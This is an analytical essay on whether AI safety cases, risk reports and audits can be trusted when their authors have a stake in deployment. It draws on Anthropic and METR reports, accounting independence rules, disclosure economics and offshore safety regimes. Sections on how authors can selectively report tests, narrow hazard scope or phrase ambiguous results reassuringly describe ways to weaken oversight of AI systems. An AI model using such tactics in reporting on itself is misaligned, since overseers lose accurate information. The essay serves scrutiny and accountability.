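# Independence of AI safety cases and audit reports written by parties with a stake in deployment

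## Safety cases, audit reports and the meaning of independence

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish documents about how dangerous those systems are, and decide whether to release a system based partly on those documents. The company's own staff usually write them. An outside organisation that tests the system or comments on the company's reasoning usually needs the company's permission to see anything that isn't public, and it may also want the company's money or early access to its next model. Financial auditors, courts and drug regulators have long experience with reports whose writers have a stake in the conclusions, while AI developers have only a few years of it.

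Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 is a clear example of a developer assessing its own systems. In it, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models set out to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the company's precautions. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in-house experts draft each such report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out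 the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for deployment.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The meaning of this pledge depends on how "auditor" and "independent" are defined, and people in the field use both words loosely.

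### The documents

In a safety case, a developer or operator sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant obeying fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant was safe. Under the safety case approach, a system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Critics reply that good safety cases are very hard to write or review, so they can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

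Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a present-day AI model. Its main claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the model could not do such harm even if it tried (an inability argument). To make this testable, the developer breaks the claim down into "red lines", capabilities that the model must not have. One might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The evidence includes test results with the scripts that produced them, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and a record of the experts who chose the red lines. The case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, and the developer must write a new case once later improvements use up a stated safety margin.

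Test results alone do not establish the figure of one in ten million. A failed test shows that the model is probably below a red line, but a further argument is needed to show that a model below all the red lines is as safe as the top claim requires. That argument is a matter of judgement, and the developer normally supplies it. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it. They describe the reviewer as an independent third party in their summary, but in the body of the paper they also allow for an internal reviewer.

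A system card is a more modest document that a developer publishes with a new model and that includes safety test results. NPR notes that it can give little detail about how the developer reached those results. Anthropic's risk reports cover much of the same ground, but they come out every three to six months and cover all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. They must also contain an overall judgement, in which Anthropic commits to estimating the risk that remains after its precautions and explaining whether, and why, the benefits justify it. The drafters of a risk report therefore have to argue for or against carrying on, as well as report measurements.

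*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It distinguishes auditing from evaluation, which is any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and from verification, which is checking whether a particular claim is true. It uses "assessment" as an umbrella term. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that the auditor must have formal access to the system and that the audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

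By these standards, much of what the press calls auditing does not qualify. Some people called METR an auditor because of its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude, but METR objected and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the release decision. METR also could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a task) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

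### First, second and third parties

Auditors usually sort assessments by who carries them out. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a first-party audit as one a company conducts of its own products. A second-party audit comes from the other side of a contract, such as a city buying facial-recognition software or a firm the city hires to test it for bias. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body that is engaged specifically for the audit and usually works to standards set in advance.

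*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines these categories differently. It counts contractors the developer hires, including the big accountancy firms, as second parties, and only organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer as third parties. A consultancy that a developer pays to examine its model is therefore a third party under the first scheme and a second party under this one. *Outsider Oversight* acknowledges the disagreement and attributes it to the fact that the developer pays the consultant.

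Read literally, the stricter definition excludes most assessors who see unreleased models or internal records, because they normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract. The third parties that remain are mainly academics, journalists and campaigners who work from the outside, and whose work, according to *Outsider Oversight*, does not conventionally count as auditing. The looser definition is too broad, because it puts an unpaid nonprofit and a consultancy with millions in fees under one label. It is more informative to call any outside examiner an assessor and then ask what the assessor stands to gain or lose.

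### What an author can have at stake

The obvious stake is money. An employee who drafts a safety case is paid by the company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. The employee may also hold shares, and can then lose a great deal of money at once by writing an unfavourable report. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic planned to go public that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. An outside firm may hope for the next contract, or for other business from the same client.

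Some assessors take no fee but still depend on the developer for access to its models, without which they would have little to evaluate. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. According to NPR, METR disclosed that working with non-public models and receiving free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with those companies.

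People who develop a test also have a stake in it, though a less obvious one. A team that has spent two years building a test has a motive to believe that it measures something, and to be slow to say that a model has become too capable for it. This applies as much to an outside institute whose reputation rests on its test suite as to a developer's own staff.

Concern for reputation can discourage or encourage candor. An assessor may fear becoming known as difficult to work with, or as having missed a danger. Anthropic tries to use the second fear. It wants outside reviewers whose reputational and other incentives make them likely to be candid, and its example of unsuitable reviewers is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

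Commitment to a cause can also bias a reviewer. An organisation that has argued for years that developers should stop building more capable models would find it embarrassing to certify one as safe, and its donors might not like it. Developers' employees can have similar commitments. Anthropic argues in its policy that a developer who paused alone would let its least careful rivals set the pace and could no longer do useful safety research. An employee who believes this has a moral reason as well as a financial one to want the next model released, and bias is harder to notice in oneself when it comes from a moral reason. Anthropic's minimum conflict-of-interest conditions for outside reviewers cover financial interests and close personal relationships (family, romance, a shared home), but not convictions for or against release.

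### The accountants' five threats

In its code of ethics, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) groups the circumstances that endanger an accountant's judgement into five "threats", all of which have counterparts in AI.

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will improperly influence judgement. The code's first example is an accountant with a direct financial interest in a client. A safety researcher who holds shares in the developer and drafts its risk report before a stock-market listing is in the same position.

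- Self-review arises when people have to evaluate their own earlier work, or a colleague's, and rely on it. Engineers who design a filter against requests about biological weapons and then write the passage on how well the filter works face this threat. A stranger case appeared in August 2026. Anthropic asked an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 to review the section of its new risk report on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their makers did not intend. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), the model took 24 minutes, judged the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believes internally, and made three criticisms, one of them that a passage was more reassuring than the facts warranted.

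- Advocacy means promoting a client's position so far that objectivity suffers, for instance by lobbying for the client or promoting its shares. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has an agreement with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by businesses, NPR found, and the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

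- Familiarity grows out of a long or close relationship, which can make an accountant too sympathetic to a client or too ready to accept its work. An assessor who has tested one developer's models for years, and whose former colleagues now work there, may come to accept explanations that a newcomer would query.

- Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure, including the threat of dismissal. One of the code's examples fits AI uncomfortably well: the accountant feels pressured to agree because the client has more expertise on the matter in question. A small institute that disputes a developer's reading of its own model is nearly always in that position, and it may also fear exclusion from the next round of testing.

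The code requires accountants to identify threats, judge whether each is at an acceptable level and, if not, remove the cause, apply safeguards or decline the work. Identifying a threat is not a finding of misconduct. Nobody holds AI assessors to an equivalent code, but several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest.

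The accountants' list is itself skewed, because most of its examples concern an auditor who becomes too friendly to the client, the usual danger when the client pays. It applies less easily to an assessor who is set on finding an AI system dangerous. That wish could count as an "other interest" under self-interest, or as confirmation bias, which the code lists separately, but IESBA's definition of the advocacy threat covers only those who promote the position of a client or employer.

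### Independence in fact and in appearance

IESBA divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means that a person reaches a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances are so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

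An assessor can be independent in fact without being independent in appearance. A developer's employee may be unmoved by her shares and report exactly what she finds, but an informed outsider has no grounds to assume this. Conversely, an assessor who privately hopes for a job at the developer may look independent to the public because she has no visible tie to it. She would still lack independence in appearance under the code, because the imaginary third party weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or could be expected to know, including any the public has not noticed.

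Much of the argument about independence is about appearance, because outsiders cannot inspect an assessor's state of mind. When METR published a study of Anthropic's research pace in November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may well be right, but a reader can check only the circumstances of the study. Anthropic invited the assessors, supplied the data and, as McCandlish said in the same statement, "redacted a lot".

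Neither kind of independence guarantees competence or a correct answer. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements may benefit from inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts but have too little access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR, although AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time, and even honest testers could miss something in four days.

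Authors with a stake in deployment sometimes report findings that hurt their own interests. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms that its outside contractors used, across nearly 133 million exchanges. Clubic reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". An assessor without access to the company's internal systems could hardly have found the fault.

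### Who writes what at present

At Anthropic, employees write the risk reports and executives approve them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, receive the reports after approval. They must approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the danger anyway. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

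The other large developers follow a broadly similar procedure, though less of it is public. OpenAI issues its own system cards, and the one for GPT-4 described what its outside testers had been unable to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for such companies, describes third-party assessments as a way, "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add independence of method and supplement the developer's expertise. The developer therefore still writes the first draft of the safety argument. Some assessors publish their full reports on their own websites, but for others the public may see only what the developer chooses to mention in the system card.

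## How much a verdict from an interested author tells the reader

A reader can treat a safety report as a piece of evidence, much like a blood test, and ask how much more probable its verdict would be if the system were unsafe than if it were safe. That number is the verdict's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest when written in odds:

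odds that the system is unsafe after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal "neutral". An author's stake in deployment makes a reassuring verdict less informative by moving its ratio towards 1.

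### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new model in ten is unsafe, which makes the odds 1 to 9 before any report. A disinterested assessor flags 80% of unsafe models and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones, and calls the rest safe. An unsafe model therefore gets a "safe" verdict 20% of the time, and a safe model gets one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 2.4%.

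An author with the same skill but a stake in release might suppress half of all alarms. Unsafe models would then get a "safe" verdict 60% of the time and safe models 95% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 0.63, so a "safe" verdict would lower the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 6.6%. In a batch of 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe, the disinterested assessor would pass 20 unsafe models and the interested author would pass 60. An author who suppressed every alarm would pass every model, including all 100 unsafe ones, so the reader would learn nothing from the verdict.

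Interested authors often know more, however, and the same arithmetic can account for this. Suppose an insider always knows whether the model is unsafe but suppresses some share of the alarms. The ratio for this insider's "safe" verdict equals the share suppressed. The verdict is therefore more informative than one from the disinterested assessor, who misses a fifth of unsafe models, as long as the insider suppresses less than about 22% of alarms. If the insider suppresses half, a "safe" verdict lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 5.3%, despite the insider's perfect knowledge. Whether a developer's own report is worth more than an outsider's depends on the gap in knowledge and the rate of suppression, and outsiders can seldom measure either.

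A verdict is also less informative when the reader is unsure how often the author suppresses alarms. Suppose an author suppresses none, but the reader thinks it equally likely that the author suppresses half of them. The "safe" verdict then lowers the chance that the system is unsafe to about 4.6% instead of 2.4%. An author who is independent in fact but not in appearance can't avoid this by being more honest.

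A developer can also suppress an outside assessor's findings if it controls what gets published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and gave all of them 0% on one item, a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Without that commitment, readers have to guess whether a company suppresses reports, though its absence doesn't prove that any company does.

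### Why bad news keeps its value

The interested author in the example raises an alarm on 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, half the disinterested assessor's rates of 80% and 10%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore 8 for both, and an alarm from either raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 47%.

That result assumes the author suppresses true and false alarms equally often. True alarms may well be harder to suppress, because the evidence behind them is stronger, more colleagues have seen it, and the danger may be discovered later anyway. If the author suppresses only a quarter of true alarms but still half of false ones, alarms reach the reader for 60% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, and the ratio rises to 12.

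| Author's behaviour | Chance the model is unsafe after a "safe" verdict | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses nothing | 2.4% | 8 | 47% |
| Suppresses half of all alarms | 6.6% | 8 | 47% |
| Suppresses half of false alarms and a quarter of true ones | 4.5% | 12 | 57% |

Admissions against interest, statements that damage the person who makes them, carry so much weight because the author had a reason to stay silent and the evidence was strong enough to outweigh it. When Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters, readers had little reason to suspect exaggeration. They would have had more reason to doubt a report from Anthropic that the filters worked perfectly.

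An admission is weaker evidence if the author tries hardest to suppress the most serious alarms. If the author suppresses three-quarters of true alarms and half of false ones, for example, the ratio drops to 4. An admission is also weaker evidence when it does the author little harm. A company that admits to a fault it has already repaired loses much less than one whose finding would stop a launch, and it may gain a reputation for candour that makes its next reassurance more persuasive.

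The effect reverses when the author has a stake in finding danger. If a critic reports half of all "safe" findings as alarms, an alarm from that critic raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 15%. A "safe" verdict lowers it to 2.4%, exactly as a disinterested assessor's would. A campaigner who has spent years warning about a company's models and then clears one of them therefore deserves particular attention.

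### Tests that the reader never hears about

Authors can mislead readers without changing any result, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each of which has a 20% chance of missing the danger in an unsafe model. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% (0.2^5), but the chance that at least one misses it is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). A developer that is free to publish only its best result can therefore show a genuine pass for about two out of three unsafe models.

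The same accurately reported pass can lead to very different estimates of danger, depending on what the reader knows about the other tests. Using the earlier false-alarm rate of 10%, a reader who assumes there was only one test would put the chance of danger at 2.4%. A reader who knows that the developer ran five tests and would publish any pass it got would put it at about 7%. A reader who sees the full record of one pass and four alarms would put it at 99%.

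The figure of 0.03% also depends on the tests failing for unrelated reasons. If all five rely on the same weak method of drawing out a model's abilities, they may all miss the danger, and in the worst case five passes are no stronger evidence than one.

To interpret a single result, a reader has to know every test the author ran, including tests on earlier versions of the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about unreported runs on previous versions and about how the authors deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning the risk that some results are never reported. Researchers in other fields try to solve this problem by registering their tests in advance.

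*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses an author who commits to one public test and can then run more tests in private and reveal only some of them. Its motivating case is the drug industry, where Merck delayed releasing data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

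Their main example translates easily to a developer and a regulator. The regulator blocks a system if the chance that it is good is below one third, allows full release above two thirds, and allows limited release in between. Suppose the public test puts that chance at one half. The developer can now run a decisive test privately and publish it only if the result is good, which wins full release for a good system and keeps limited release for a bad one. A regulator who expects this will treat the absence of a follow-up result as a bad sign. The regulator therefore has reason to suspect a hidden test after a middling verdict like this one, but not after a verdict of three quarters, because the developer then already has full release and gains nothing from further testing.

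Dai and colleagues also find that the suspicion disappears if the reader knows the maximum number of extra tests the author could have run, because the author can then run that many and publish them all to prove that nothing is missing. If the reader is unsure of the maximum, the author may end up worse off than if it could commit to running no private tests. However, Dai and colleagues note that *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), which studies a similar set-up with a looser definition of equilibrium, gives conditions under which the author loses nothing in at least one equilibrium. An outsider usually has no idea what the maximum is for an AI developer, since the company can rerun a test on its own model whenever it likes.

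### When silence is bad news

There is an optimistic argument that an author's stake should not matter, because sensible readers will assume the worst about whatever the author leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it and may withhold information but not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

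Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the fullest box gains by labelling it, which lowers buyers' estimate of the boxes that remain unlabelled. The seller with the next-fullest box then has a reason to label it too, and so on down to the empty box. Milgrom proves a similar result for any interested party who supplies data to a decision-maker, such as a salesman or a regulated firm. If this held for AI, readers would treat a missing test result as a failed one, so developers would publish everything and their stake in deployment would do little harm.

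Milgrom states that his result depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also shows that if the buyer has time for only 20 of the seller's 200 results, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the 20 most favourable and the buyer concludes that the other 180 are no better than the worst of those. A short system card drawn from a large set of tests should be read the same way.

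Unravelling fails when readers don't know what the author knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without hurting the firm's future earnings. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, describes the model economists now name after Dye, in which some authors have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the simple case of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is bad can say nothing and pass for one whose test was inconclusive.

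Grossman's apple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and half of the sellers have never counted theirs. The uncounted boxes are unlabelled and hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who have counted will stay silent if they have fewer than about 41 apples, because the average unlabelled box, counted or not, also holds about 41. Buyers therefore can't distinguish the worst two-fifths of the counted boxes from the uncounted ones. If nine in ten sellers have counted, the cut-off falls to about 24. When all sellers have counted and buyers know it, the cut-off is zero and unravelling is complete.

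Readers should therefore judge an author's silence by how much the author could have known. Rappoport proves a general version of this, that authors do better if the reader believes they hold less evidence, whatever they actually hold. He cites a study of the "CSI effect", which found that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence. In AI, an outside institute that had a model for four days may have nothing to report on a given danger because it ran out of time before testing for it. The developer had months, its own staff and full access, so its silence on the same danger should count for more. Developers therefore have a motive to stay vague about which tests they ran.

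Longer chains of reporting may make matters worse. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, model a line of people who each add one observation to those they inherited, choose which to pass on, and want the next person to be optimistic. As messages get through more reliably, people pass on less, until only the most favourable observations survive. This happens because someone who receives good news also suspects that a run of bad news was left out, so only very good news is worth passing on. Antić and Pei have parents and managers in mind. A test result passed from an engineer to a drafter to an executive takes a similar route, but the chain is short and the people in it can ask each other questions, which the model does not allow.

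An author may also have good reasons to withhold information. Publishing the details of a test on biological weapons might help someone build one, and companies have trade secrets. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure for such cases. Researchers could share prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who repeat the work. Or they could at least register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. Even registering it would let readers tell a withheld result from a test that never took place.

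Evidence from ordinary markets suggests that readers and sellers fall well short of what the theory predicts. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review this evidence in *When Life Gives You AI* and conclude that unravelling is often incomplete, because sellers delay bad news, bury it or make it hard to understand. When nutrition labels are voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food tend to use them, while makers of less healthy food often don't. Erlei and colleagues expect the same from AI suppliers, who can promote favourable benchmarks and say little about limitations.

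### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling also requires that authors cannot lie, or that readers will catch them if they do. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Economists call a claim like the doctor's cheap talk if the speaker faces no direct penalty for making it falsely.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed speaker's interests differ from the listener's, cheap talk in effect gives the listener only a broad range that contains the truth. The speaker can reveal everything if the two share the same interests, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes explain, but the talk conveys nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

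Suppose risk runs from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and the developer always wants the reader to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the reader's estimate and the estimate that side wants. A precise number is not credible, because the reader knows the developer would understate it. The developer can credibly send at most two messages: "below 70", which the reader takes to mean 35 on average, and "above 70", which the reader takes to mean 85 on average. A developer whose true risk is exactly 70 wants the reader to believe 60, midway between 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the developer wants to shift the reader's estimate by 25 points or more, no message is credible.

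Phrases such as "very low" and "low but not negligible" in risk reports resemble these broad ranges. Finer wording would not necessarily tell readers more. The theory does leave some room for trust where interests overlap, and a developer, like the public, loses if its model causes a catastrophe. How far their interests overlap is hard to say, especially if the developer believes a rival would release something worse.

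Real reports fall between checkable disclosure and cheap talk, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as the ends of a continuum. A developer risks legal trouble and exposure by its own staff if it invents a test result, but it risks very little if it describes an ambiguous result in an encouraging way.

### Which parts of a report lose most

An author's stake matters least when others can reproduce the results. If an outsider runs the same test on the same model and gets the same score, it hardly matters who ran it first. But outsiders rarely have access to the unreleased model or the version without safeguards, and a result that only the developer can reproduce is closer to a claim than to evidence others can check.

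A complete log of every test, with its date, model version and outcome, addresses selective reporting directly because the reader can count the failures. This works only if the reader has some assurance that the log is complete, for instance because someone other than the author keeps it. Even a complete log is no help if the tests are irrelevant to safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a company dutifully reports metrics that have little to do with actual safety.

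An author's stake in deployment reduces the value of a handful of results as evidence much more when the log behind them is missing, even if every result is accurate. It reduces the value of descriptions of ambiguous results even further, because the author chooses the words and nobody can prove them false.

Overall judgements lose the most weight when their author has a stake in deployment. A reader could in principle repeat the red-line tests in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, but nobody can repeat the judgement that links those tests to the case's top claim, or the judgement that a model's benefits justify its risks. Yet an insider's knowledge could also help most with these judgements, because much of what engineers know about a system never appears in a test score. A developer that wants readers to give its judgement weight can break it into smaller claims that others can check, and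 say in advance which findings would change it.

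## How a stake shapes a safety case from scope to wording

British law relies on this kind of insider knowledge when it makes oil companies write the safety cases for their own offshore platforms. The rule followed the loss of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where leaking hydrocarbons exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Its operator, Occidental, had a permit system to control maintenance work, but workers did not follow it properly. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*, the safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems. Managers who had never checked the system independently assumed things were "going all right", although a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at corporate headquarters earlier that year.

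Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Cullen also criticised the Department of Energy's safety inspectors and recommended giving their job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). He therefore recommended that the operator, which had the largest stake, write the safety case and that a different body take over reviewing it.

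The government introduced the first offshore safety case regulations in 1992. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) describes a regime that "places responsibility on those who create the risks", often called the duty-holder principle. An operator commits an offence if it runs an installation without a case that HSE has accepted. Since 2005 each installation has had one case for its whole life. The operator must review it thoroughly every five years and obtain HSE's acceptance before making any significant change. Over 25 years a typical production platform now needs about 6 submissions instead of 16, and HSE's inspectors spend the time saved checking whether operators do what their cases describe.

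### The case for interested authors

One argument for having operators write their own safety cases is that they know their equipment. Another is that writing the case forces them to think about the dangers, which they can avoid doing if they buy it from a consultant. Lord Cullen heard evidence on this in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a decade after Piper Alpha. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, cites this evidence to argue that safety cases should be "home-grown".

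Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument for AI. Developers can choose the methods that best suit each system, which matters when the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. The public also benefits from the developers' expertise and resources. Having to write out an explicit argument can also lead a developer to notice gaps in its own reasoning.

The vast majority of people HSE surveyed considered safety cases the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. But the respondents were operators, workers' safety representatives and regulators, all of whom work within the offshore regime, and HSE was assessing rules it enforces itself. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a separate panel under Professor Geoffrey Maitland concluded that the British system was on the whole robust. Thompson and Taylor,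 consultants in the industry, accept that writing a case during design reduces the risk of accidents, but they complain that cases now run to 800 pages or more and have become exercises in compliance.

The duty-holder principle is weaker when applied to AI. An offshore operator's employees live on the platform, and the company loses the platform if it burns. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer. The developer knows its system best and would suffer legally and commercially from a disaster, but it would bear a much smaller share of the harm than an oil company does when its platform explodes.

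### From the choice of hazards to the summary

An author's stake can affect a safety case before anyone runs a test, because the author decides which hazards to include. AI developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm from a few dangerous capabilities, so Buhl and colleagues discuss only catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover other risks too, including addiction to AI. A developer that earns more when people spend longer with its product has a motive to leave addiction out, and a case that omits it can still be faultless on biological weapons.

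Thresholds offer the same opportunity. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, experts help set the red lines, but the developer writes the case and could choose experts whose views it already knows. If the red line is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, a model that gives dangerous help only to biology graduates would pass.

The effort an author puts into finding faults matters especially in an inability argument, where failing to find a dangerous capability is treated as evidence that the model is safe. Finding out what a model can do may take better prompts, extra software tools, further training and several weeks of work. A developer close to a launch might assign one engineer to this for three days while thirty others spend months improving the model's coding. Its safety case could then report only accurate results and still make the model look safer than it is,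 because nobody had tried very hard to find dangerous capabilities.

Some results are ambiguous. Suppose a model completes nine of the ten steps in a simulated break-in and then stops because the test software crashes. An author who wants to release the model can record that the model failed, while a more cautious author would fix the software and run the test again. People also tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose the disinterested assessor in the earlier example, who flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, now repeats every test that raises an alarm and accepts the second result. If the two runs are independent, the assessor flags only 64% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones. The chance that a model judged safe is actually unsafe rises from 2.4% to 3.9%. Repeating an alarming test is sensible, but the author should also repeat reassuring ones.

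An author who has settled on the conclusion can also change the argument to fit it. Buhl and colleagues describe three arguments a developer could make: that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards will contain a stronger model, or that a stronger model will not use its dangerous capabilities. Each may be sound, but a developer that moves to the next argument whenever one fails may never consider that the model is too dangerous to release. Haddon-Cave gives a similar warning about goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that places a claim such as "the system is safe" above the claims that support it. He thinks the notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

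Wording can make a defect sound reassuring. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, calls one version the "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that's acceptable. An AI developer might write that a filter "blocks the great majority" of dangerous requests when it misses one in twenty. This is true, but someone who can try twenty times will probably get through. Claude Mythos 5 criticised a passage in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for a similar reason.

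Authors easily lose qualifications when they condense a long case into a summary. Kelly gives the example of a diagram with the claim that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a hazard log, where the position is less straightforward. In AI, an author could summarise four days of hurried testing as "outside experts found no dangerous biological capability". Authors without a stake do this too. Buhl and colleagues, who had no model to release, left the option of an internal reviewer out of their summary. But a stake affects which losses an author notices and corrects. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders working from public information usually can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld its negative findings.

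### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed or leaked onto a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led a two-year inquiry that ended with *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded in its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

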